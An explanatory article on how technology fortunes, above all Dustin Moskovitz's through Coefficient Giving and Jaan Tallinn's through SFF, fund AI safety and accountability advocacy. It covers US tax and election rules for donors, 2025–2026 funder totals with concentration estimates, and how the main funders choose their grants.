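# Technology fortunes as the main funders of AI policy advocacy

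## Why does AI advocacy need donors, and what may they legally pay for?

AI policy advocacy is work by groups outside government to change laws, rules or public opinion on artificial intelligence. It is distinct from technical research on AI systems, although some organisations do both. Most of these groups depend on donations, and much of the money comes from a small number of people who grew rich by founding, working for or investing in technology, cryptocurrency or AI companies. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar are among the best-known donors. Donors spend most of this money in the United States, so US tax and election law largely determines what it can legally fund.

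Advocacy staff write reports, draft model bills, meet legislators, comment on proposed regulations, and sue companies or agencies. They also run petitions and advertisements, and in the 2026 elections some advocates spent money to elect or defeat candidates. These differences matter to donors because a gift that can legally pay for a report might not be allowed to pay for a campaign advertisement.

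The groups fall broadly into two camps. AI safety groups worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a system that its developers can no longer control or one that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group and grantmaker with an endowment from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift, is a safety group. AI accountability groups work mostly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and corporate power. Several are active in the California legislature, according to Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*. One, an initiative of California Common Cause, supported a dozen bills in one year on generative AI, automated decisions, social media and privacy.

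The camps have mostly separate donors, but their demands overlap. Omidyar Network, Pierre and Pam Omidyar's philanthropic firm, funds accountability groups and endorsed 17 AI-related bills in California in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nine of them, including a major AI safety law.

### Why the public rarely pays

Nearly everyone has a stake in how governments regulate AI, but for most people it is small, or uncertain and far off. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common goal, even if all of them agree on it and would gain from it, unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward for taking part. Everyone receives the benefit whether or not they contributed, so each person does best to let the others contribute, which is known as the free-rider problem. Olson's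 argument contradicted political scientists' long-held assumption that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

Suppose a law on automated hiring would be worth $50 to each of a million job applicants, or $50 million in all, and a campaign to pass it needs $1 million. If progress is proportional to spending, each dollar given produces $50 of benefit. An applicant who gives $20 creates $1,000 of benefit, but it is spread over a million people, so the applicant's own share is a tenth of a cent. Now suppose the law would cost ten companies the same $50 million in total. If a dollar spent opposing the law averts $50 of losses, the company that spends it saves a tenth of that, $5, and so gains by spending more.

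Both sides have the same total at stake, but different numbers of people share it. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, showed that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. As evidence he pointed to consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed, most of whom belong to no organisation that works for them.

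Large groups sometimes get around the problem by offering members something non-members cannot have. Doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance, and unions have made membership a condition of employment. An AI policy group has few such benefits to offer. If it wins a rule that makes a dangerous system less likely, it cannot withhold that protection from people who did not donate.

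Olson also saw that a party who wants the common good far more than others do may provide some of it alone while the rest free-ride. A wealthy patron who funds a whole organisation is somewhat like that party. But the comparison is imperfect because Olson was writing about self-interest, and he warned that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations. Many people also give to causes without expecting a personal return, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes motives other than self-interest among its explanations of why collective action happens. Olson's argument therefore explains why dues are scarce better than it explains why patrons give.

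Groups open to any citizen multiplied in Washington during the 1960s and 1970s, which Olson's argument gave no reason to expect. The political scientist Jack Walker studied where their money came from. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he sent questionnaires to 913 national interest groups in 1980 and 1981 and received 564 usable answers. Of the citizen groups, 89% had needed outside money to start, compared with 34% of groups drawn from profit-making trades and professions, such as trade associations.

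Citizen groups also relied on outside money to keep operating. In 1980 they drew on average 42.9% of their revenue from outside patrons and 36.3% from dues. The patrons' share included gifts from individuals (17.2% of revenue), foundation grants (12.8%), and money from government and other associations. Members still contributed more than patrons in total, 47.4%, because they also bought publications and paid conference fees. Profit-sector groups got 76.8% of their revenue from dues and only 2.9% from outside patrons.

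Private individuals were the patrons most willing to take risks. Of the groups that individuals had supported, 42% had received that support as start-up money with no other type of patron involved, against 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies. Groups also tended to stay with the kind of patron that had launched them. Walker described how Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group of the 1960s, drifted away from the politics of its main funder, the United Auto Workers union. When the union ended its grants, the group's staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once.

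These figures are more than four decades old, and because the survey covered only existing groups, it missed those that had failed for lack of money. Walker also excluded research centres, public interest law firms and other non-profit corporations without members. Many AI policy groups are organisations of this kind and collect no dues, so they probably depend more on patrons than his citizen groups did.

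### Six routes for a donor's money

A donor in the United States can use six main vehicles, often several at once. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for Congress, describes the rules for the tax-exempt ones. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities, which are either private foundations or public charities. A private foundation gets its money from few sources, often a single family, while a public charity must normally show wider public support. Section 501(c)(4) covers social welfare groups, which have much more political freedom than charities.

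| Route | What it may pay for | Is the gift deductible? | Is the donor's name public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Research, education, lawsuits, work on regulations, general support for charities; heavy tax on lobbying; no election campaigns | Yes | Yes |
| Public charity | The same work, plus limited lobbying; no election campaigns | Yes | Not on its public tax return |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited lobbying for its purpose; election campaigns, if they are not its primary activity | Generally no | Generally no |
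| Limited liability company (LLC) | Whatever its owner may lawfully fund, including lobbying, politics and company shares | Only when the money goes on to a charity | No general duty to publish |
| Donor-advised fund | Mainly grants to charities, within the host charity's limits | Yes, when the money enters the account | Usually no |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending without coordination with candidates | No | Yes, but the named donor may be another organisation |

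A tax deduction can cut the cost of a charitable gift by roughly a third for a donor who pays income tax at the top rate. Such donors therefore have a strong reason to give to a charity when a charity can do the work they want to fund.

Tax rules also encourage holders of technology shares to give them to charity. Someone who has owned shares for more than a year and gives them to a public charity can normally deduct their market value without paying tax on the gain. The same applies to gifts to a private foundation if the shares trade on a stock exchange. If the company has not yet listed, the deduction for a gift to a foundation is generally limited to what the donor paid for the shares, which for a founder or early employee may be almost nothing. A donor-advised fund avoids this limit because its sponsor is a public charity. The donor takes the deduction at once and recommends grants later,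 while the sponsor holds legal control of the money. The sponsor's tax return shows who received its grants but need not show whose accounts the money came from.

Public charities report the names of their large donors to the tax authorities, but the published version of the return omits them. Private foundations must publish their donors' names, and their returns also list the grants they make. A reader can therefore often use a foundation's return to trace its money to an AI group, even when the group's own published return doesn't name its donors.

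### General support and the ban on earmarking

Congress limited lobbying by charities in 1934, apparently because some members objected to tax-deductible gifts paying for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The justices reasoned that Congress had merely declined to subsidise the group's lobbying and had not stopped the group from speaking.

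Private foundations have faced stricter rules since 1969. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes a foundation 20% of any sum it spends on lobbying. A manager who knowingly agrees to the spending can owe a further 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the expenditure in time, it owes a further tax equal to the full amount spent.

A foundation may still give to a charity that lobbies, but it may not earmark the gift for lobbying. The IRS (2004) defines an earmarked grant as one made with an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use it for that purpose. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that has received general support from a foundation and tells the foundation that a small part of its work is lobbying the state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax, even if the charity later spends the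 grant on that lobbying, because the foundation did not earmark the money for it.

The IRS's *Specific project grants* sets out a budget test for grants to a particular project. If a $1 million project on AI in hiring includes $200,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give the project up to $800,000 that year, so long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying and has no reason to doubt the budget. It need not ask who will cover the other $200,000. In practice, the charity must cover that amount with general support or with money from individuals or other sources that are free to pay for lobbying.

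This makes unrestricted money worth more to an advocacy group than a project grant of the same size. It also means that whether a grant is lawful or taxable can depend on what a programme officer and a grantee agreed by phone, which an outsider has little hope of checking.

Foundations can also fund much policy work directly. The IRS letter confirms that they may contact executive branch officials to influence regulations, since lobbying in tax law means attempts to influence a legislative body. A foundation may therefore press an agency to write rules for AI in credit scoring, but the ban on lobbying prevents it from asking a senator to vote for a bill on the same subject. It may also give to a 501(c)(4) group for charitable work such as research, provided it takes reasonable steps to ensure that none of the grant pays for lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a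 Grant to a Non-Public Charity* (2024) lists the safeguards, which include annual reports, open financial records and a promise to repay misused money.

Public charities that make grants, such as community foundations, may fund lobbying more freely than private foundations. They may earmark grants for lobbying, within their own lobbying limits. According to Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change*, the money generally counts against the limits of both the charity that gives it and the charity that spends it. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund is also a public charity, though it may set stricter terms for its accounts.

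### How much a charity may lobby

By default, the law allows a public charity to lobby so long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities. The law doesn't define this phrase as a fixed percentage. Courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, but they also weigh the time it takes and its importance to the charity's purpose. A charity that wants certainty can file a one-page form to choose the 501(h) expenditure test, which instead sets spending limits on a sliding scale.

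The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the current scale. For a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable purposes, it works out as follows:

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| **Total: $5 million** | **8%** | **$400,000** |

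The charity may spend all $400,000 on direct contact with legislators and their staff. It may spend up to $100,000 of that on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press them. GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* sets this lower ceiling at a quarter of the overall limit.

If the charity spent $480,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $80,000 above the limit, or $20,000. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of the limit, or $600,000. The IRS generally judges this over four years. Grassroots lobbying has its own 150% threshold.

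The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity with a $50 million budget may therefore spend only 2% of it on lobbying under this test. Congress wrote the scale in 1976 and has not raised it for inflation. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same brackets.

Much of an AI policy group's work does not count toward the limit, including non-partisan research, technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing, and most contact with regulators. The charity in the example could spend its other $4.6 million on such work and on lawsuits. Even so, Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen the test.

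### Lobbying and elections without a charity's limits

A campaign to pass a major AI bill can easily need more lobbying than a charity is allowed to do. Advocates usually respond by running a charity alongside a 501(c)(4) group, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in the 1983 case. The charity takes tax-deductible gifts for research and education, and the 501(c)(4) group lobbies with money that donors generally can't deduct.

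A 501(c)(4) group may also take part in elections if this is not its primary activity, but how much election work counts as primary is unsettled. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 and dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones. Since 2020 these groups have had to report the size of each large gift to the IRS but not the donor's name, which they must still keep on file for inspection.

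An LLC gives a donor the most freedom. It is an ordinary company, so the owner can make grants, buy shares and pay for lobbying from one office, but gets no deduction for anything that does not go to charity. Omidyar Network, for example, has contributed $1.94 billion since 2004, of which $739 million went to for-profit companies. It has also publicly endorsed California bills, which would be risky for a private foundation because a foundation owes tax if it tells legislators its view of a specific bill.

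The main vehicle for election spending is the super PAC. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, but it can accept contributions without the limits that apply to other federal political committees (Congressional Research Service, 2018). It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. However, if the donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the filing names the group, and the person who supplied the money may not appear in any public record. CREW (2023), which campaigns for government ethics, has criticised this secrecy.

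## How much of the money comes from technology fortunes?

There is no complete count of the money behind AI policy advocacy. The best available figures cover grants for AI safety, so they include a lot of technical research and omit most of the money for accountability groups. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total in those figures. Most of the money it directs comes from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made at Facebook.

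Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and a growing number of other donors on which grants to make. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It has directed about $7 billion to these causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

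### Grants by funder in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed yearly count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs an online donation platform and appears in its own list. The compiler worked from grant databases, announcements, job advertisements and private messages, and many of the figures are best guesses. These are the figures as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
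|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises, not named |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
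| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors, not named |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Partly Coefficient Giving |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Users of its platform |
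| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Donations to it and to the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Coefficient's share is 409 ÷ 566, or 72%, in 2025 and 1,000 ÷ 1,852, or 54%, in 2026.

The leader's share doesn't show how evenly the other funders divide the rest. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each share and adds up the results. The index is 1 if a single funder gives everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts. For 2025 the sum is:

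0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

The same calculation for 2026 gives 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, although the 2026 column lists thirteen names. For comparison, the US antitrust authorities' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

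Coefficient expects to more than double its giving in 2026, but its share falls because others are increasing theirs even faster and the OpenAI Foundation has entered the field. Without that foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that recent public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

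### How reliable these figures are

The 2025 result changes little under other reasonable assumptions. Coefficient's $409 million combines its $324 million AI fund with an $85 million fund that covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Leaving out the second fund lowers Coefficient's share to 67%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would make its share 69%.

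The smaller funders in the table affect Coefficient's share less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of SFF's money that year went to AI, and excluding the rest raises Coefficient's share to 73%. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it gave out a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. If it had spent $30 million of that in 2025, Coefficient would still have provided 69% of the total.

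The 2026 figures are much less certain. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone, and had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September. However, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it will give away about $2 billion in 2026, and TNW reports that roughly half of this is for global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and all other causes. The most likely explanation is that the first figure includes the full value of multi-year grants when Coefficient commits to them, while Berger's includes less of that value.

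Other forecasts have changed a lot within months. The $200 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors and directs their gifts, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The summer edition of the bulletin instead estimated about $350 million for the year. Longview's website had reported $89 million of cumulative AI giving at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June, and the compiler doubled that increase. The higher estimate reduces Coefficient's share to 50%.

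The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. If the foundation gives only $130 million, Coefficient's share rises to 58%. SFF had expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million.

Some money is also counted twice. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes grants, received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025, so some of the money it gives away may be Coefficient's. The double counting is small relative to the total, and removing BlueDot's row changes Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

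### Whose fortunes are behind the funds?

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter gives no figure for how much of that outside money went to AI.

If Good Ventures supplied four-fifths of Coefficient's AI grants, as it did of Coefficient's other grants, it gave about $327 million, or 58% of the year's total for AI safety. Its share would be about 37% if all $200 million from Coefficient's other donors went to AI, and 72% if none of it did.

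Tallinn's $35 million through SFF and the Schmidts' $10 million also come from technology fortunes. Adding them brings the identifiable technology money to about 66% of the 2025 total, with a possible range of 45% to 80%. Most of the remaining donors are unnamed, and some may also have made their money in technology, so the true share could be higher.

The funds are also less separate than they look in the table. Of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Moskovitz also tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process modelled on SFF's, and Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. An advocacy group that Coefficient turns down can apply to these funds and be judged by different people, but it may still be asking for Moskovitz's money.

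### Cumulative counts

Other researchers have added up the giving over many years. The best known is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the AI safety movement. Her Techdirt article *2023*, a review of that year's public alarm about AI, gives a total of half a billion dollars since 2014. Its sources include funders' websites and public grant databases.

Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt's figure was more than $1 billion by late 2025. Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money to four people: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All four made their fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency, which supports the general pattern in the yearly figures.

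The total covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as efforts to reduce it, so it includes laboratory research and is not a measure of lobbying alone. It also includes past gifts from Bankman-Fried, who has not been a funder since FTX collapsed in 2022.

Manifund's own database, Trace, shows a larger total. When it launched in August 2026, *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion from over 700 funders. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion from over 800. Most of these funders are very small next to Coefficient, so their number doesn't mean the funding has a broad base.

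Trace is larger partly because it includes guesses for funders that publish nothing. Manifund also warns that AI software assigned most of the labels for each grant's purpose, and that some may be wrong. Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million in total giving.

### How much pays for advocacy?

None of these totals separates advocacy from research. For Coefficient, subtracting technical work gives a rough ceiling on advocacy spending. Its grants for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from the $324 million in its AI fund leaves $167 million for everything else, including advocacy, forecasting, training, information security and academic work on governance. The ceiling is approximate because the two figures come from different records. The CEO cites more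 than 200 technical grants in a letter, but the public list for the whole AI fund has only 189 grants.

The grants themselves give a better idea of the mix. One page of Open Philanthropy's public database from early 2025 lists 24 grants with published amounts, worth $27.9 million in total. Sorting them by title and recipient gives this breakdown:

| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
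| Advocacy, named as such in the title | 2 | $2.9M | 10% |
| Other policy work, including research and training | 6 | $11.2M | 40% |
| Technical research, forecasting and other work | 16 | $13.8M | 50% |

The two advocacy grants went to Global Shield ($2.32 million) and Good Ancestors Policy ($580,000), both of which also work on catastrophic risks other than AI. The second group includes $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford University, $3.4 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and $1.6 million for SeedAI, a Washington policy group. It also includes $241,000 for a project on export controls for AI chips.

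If the whole $324 million was split the same way, about $34 million would have gone to advocacy in the narrow sense and about $163 million to policy work of every kind. The sample is small, and the Oxford grant alone makes up a fifth of it. Technical grants more than tripled over the year, so the policy share probably fell after these grants. The narrow figure also leaves out any advocacy by SeedAI and the research institutes. A fair estimate for 2025 is a few tens of millions of dollars for advocacy, roughly a tenth of Coefficient's AI grants.

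Advocates' accounts are consistent with advocacy receiving a small share of the money. The Center for AI Policy, which pressed Congress for strong AI laws, has closed. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by a former staff member, partly blames the group's own hiring mistakes and partly funders who preferred research to advocacy. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues more broadly that research charities have plenty of money while 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely, are badly short of it. These writers have a reason to stress the shortage because they want donors to give more to advocacy, but the grant records also suggest one.

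Public records could greatly understate the total because the gifts most likely to pay for lobbying, those to 501(c)(4) groups, are also the hardest to trace.

### How much groups depend on one donor

Research groups can depend almost entirely on Coefficient. Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as Resolution's only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

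An organization with several funders can have a similar dependence on one of them. FAR.AI, a research group that also planned to set up a governance team, thanked a "diverse group" of five principal supporters, including Coefficient, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a September 2025 grant from Coefficient of $28.7 million over three years. If the total was close to $30 million, that grant made up about 95% of it.

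Grants of this size are becoming more common. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

Advocacy groups disclose less about their donors. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* describes the Secure AI Project, a 501(c)(4) group that works on AI legislation, as especially keen to attract individual donors, whatever amount they give, because they would show a broader base of support. This suggests that the group's current base is narrow, but it doesn't show who the current donors are.

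AI for the People, an accountability group, has funding spread more evenly among its donors. Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists nine funders that together gave $2.4 million between 2020 and 2024. The largest, the MacArthur Foundation, gave $570,000, or 24%. Of the three largest, only the Craig Newmark Foundation draws on a technology fortune, which came from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. It gave $450,000, or 19%. These finances look very different from FAR.AI's, though one small group cannot represent all accountability groups.

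### Is Coefficient the main funder of advocacy?

Coefficient is clearly the main funder of AI safety as a whole. It is harder to establish whether it is also the main funder of advocacy, because nobody knows the total. The narrow estimate of $34 million is about what SFF gave to all its causes in 2025, and a little over half of what Longview directed to AI safety. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and compulsory off-switches, so a good part of SFF's money may support advocacy.

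The Future of Life Institute could be another rival. Manifund leaves it out of the table, although the institute made $7.1 million in grants in 2025. The institute also uses the endowment from Buterin's cryptocurrency gift to campaign directly, and a count of grants doesn't include that spending.

Even if one of these funders spends more on advocacy than Coefficient, the money probably still comes from a technology fortune. SFF's money comes from Skype and now Facebook, and the Future of Life Institute's endowment comes from cryptocurrency. Longview is the exception because its donors are mostly unnamed.

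The larger uncertainty is about accountability groups, because these counts include few of their funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation alone announced over $75 million in AI grants for 2025, though Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) shows that some of this money paid for uses of AI such as advice to farmers. In Europe, 17 partners financed a fund that supported 60 organisations that year, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*. There is therefore strong evidence that technology fortunes are the main source of money for AI safety groups, but much weaker evidence that they are for AI policy advocacy as a whole.

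## How do the largest AI safety donors decide what to fund?

Coefficient Giving's staff choose grants and ask a donor to approve them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a changing panel of outsiders to score applicants, and software turns the scores into suggested grant amounts that the donor can accept or alter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) owns its endowment, so its leaders decide what to fund.

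### Coefficient Giving: staff recommend and a donor approves

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and later co-founded the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had no fixed idea of what to support when they began giving about 15 years ago. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that most people told them to follow their passions, and that this advice had not helped them much. They partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the project grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

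Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own. In 2023, $575 million of its giving, or 99%, went to grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended.

Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes before they choose grants. They look for problems that affect many people deeply, attract little other money and seem possible to improve. In global health, they can often estimate the benefit per dollar. Coefficient Giving (2025) says such estimates are less useful for goals like reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, where staff rank proposals against each other and rely more on judgement. Decisions about AI policy grants therefore depend a good deal on who makes them.

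Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages:

1. An investigator on the staff identifies a possible grantee, holds a first conversation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. Most grantees come from the staff's own searches, although Coefficient also runs some open calls.
2. The investigator studies the group's plans, its likely difficulties and what it would do with larger or smaller sums. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months.
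3. The investigator submits a longer case to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within two weeks. Coefficient calls a yes at this point "conditional approval".
4. Coefficient sends a formal recommendation to the body that holds the money. This may be Good Ventures, the sponsor of a donor-advised fund or Coefficient's own public charity. That body carries out legal checks and makes the final decision.
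5. After payment, the investigator asks for updates, commonly every six months. A renewal needs a new investigation.

Certain senior staff also control small pools of money for grants that skip the standard approval.

The donor almost never refuses a grant at the fourth stage. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Moskovitz and Tuna still have significant influence, because staff know roughly what Good Ventures will pay for and have no reason to spend months on a grant it would reject. For example, Good Ventures told them that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and in 2024 it withdrew from several fields.

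The couple also help govern the organisation that advises them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four managers on the board of the company that employs its grantmakers: Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. The couple can therefore influence the choice of causes before a recommendation reaches their foundation.

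Staff also influence the donors. Tuna said that for years she did not share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind as she saw AI advance and came to trust the people closest to the work.

### What "Open Philanthropy is funding X" means

Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, said that outsiders usually guessed wrongly why it had turned a group down. Staff might think a project was good but better suited to another donor, or might have other priorities that quarter.

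Good Ventures was the largest donor taking advice, but Muehlhauser's colleagues also regularly advised more than 20 others on catastrophic risks, and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money in the previous year. Some of it went to groups Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting. These donors had their own restrictions and declined most of the recommendations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that people should stop using the phrase "Open Philanthropy is funding X". It had once meant that staff had referred a grant to Good Ventures, which approved practically everything, so applicants who were refused could infer roughly what the staff thought of their work. Once Good Ventures ruled out whole areas, a group could be turned down even if the staff thought highly of its work. Muehlhauser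 agreed about the phrase and said his team was already changing its wording.

Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much had changed in practice. Habryka claimed that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences mattered far more than other donors'. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as influence. Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on its advice. On these figures, Good Ventures supplied at most 86% of the total (600 ÷ 700). But Habryka wanted to leave out money that other donors would have given anyway. For one pooled fund, he credited Open Philanthropy with about half of what the others had put in. Applying the same discount to all $100 million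 raises Good Ventures' share to 92% (600 ÷ 650).

By 2025 Good Ventures' share had fallen to about 80%, or 89% with Habryka's discount, so 95% is now too high for Coefficient as a whole. It could still be right for some causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside money came to more than $300 million over two years and that most of it went to global health. But Habryka accepted that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, which he knew less about.

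Coefficient has since made it easier for other donors to take part, either by giving to a shared fund for one cause or by asking for their own list of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* says that donors who ask for their own list receive vetted recommendations monthly, quarterly or annually, and can pay the grantees themselves or leave the paperwork to Coefficient.

### A separate fund for lobbying

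Good Ventures would owe tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, so Coefficient can recommend such grants to the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group. Kindora, a company that compiles data on grantmakers, lists these grants under the fund's old name, Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

In fiscal year 2025 the fund gave $2.95 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI regulation. It also gave $400,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI and $100,000 to Future Tech Insights to improve public understanding of AI safety. Including four smaller or more technical grants, it gave about $3.8 million to AI causes, or 23% of its $16.8 million in total giving. Its largest grant overall, $6.4 million, went to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which works on criminal justice.

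These AI grants equal less than 1% of the $409 million that Coefficient directed to AI safety and related risks in 2025, although the accounting years may not match and advocacy can also receive money through charities. Still, the small sum is consistent with Muehlhauser's statement that most of the organisation's AI money had gone to training people and basic research, and less to advocacy for specific measures. He said this was because staff were so unsure how large the risks were and how to reduce them.

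Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million for each of them. It is also trying to create more groups to fund through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives that was online by September 2026.

Habryka objects to the model of full-time grantmakers. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, he argued that they lack direct experience of the work they judge. He also said that Coefficient had largely given up GiveWell's practice of publishing its reasoning in enough detail for donors to follow. Habryka also competes with the funders he criticizes, because Lightcone now runs its own grant process.

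### Jaan Tallinn's money and priorities

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet calling service Skype. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography, also describes him as a co-founder of FLI and an active investor in start-ups. He was an early investor in Anthropic. The grants SFF organises, mostly with his money, grew from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024 and were $35 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

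Tallinn publishes his priorities for each round. He wants to fund efforts to restrict AI through:

- certification of data centres
- speed limits
- liability laws
- labelling requirements
- veto committees
- off-switches

He also wants to support constructive work, such as AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, safety specifications, and controls built into computer hardware. Most of the restrictions would need new laws or regulations, so his list leans much more towards advocacy than Coefficient's record does.

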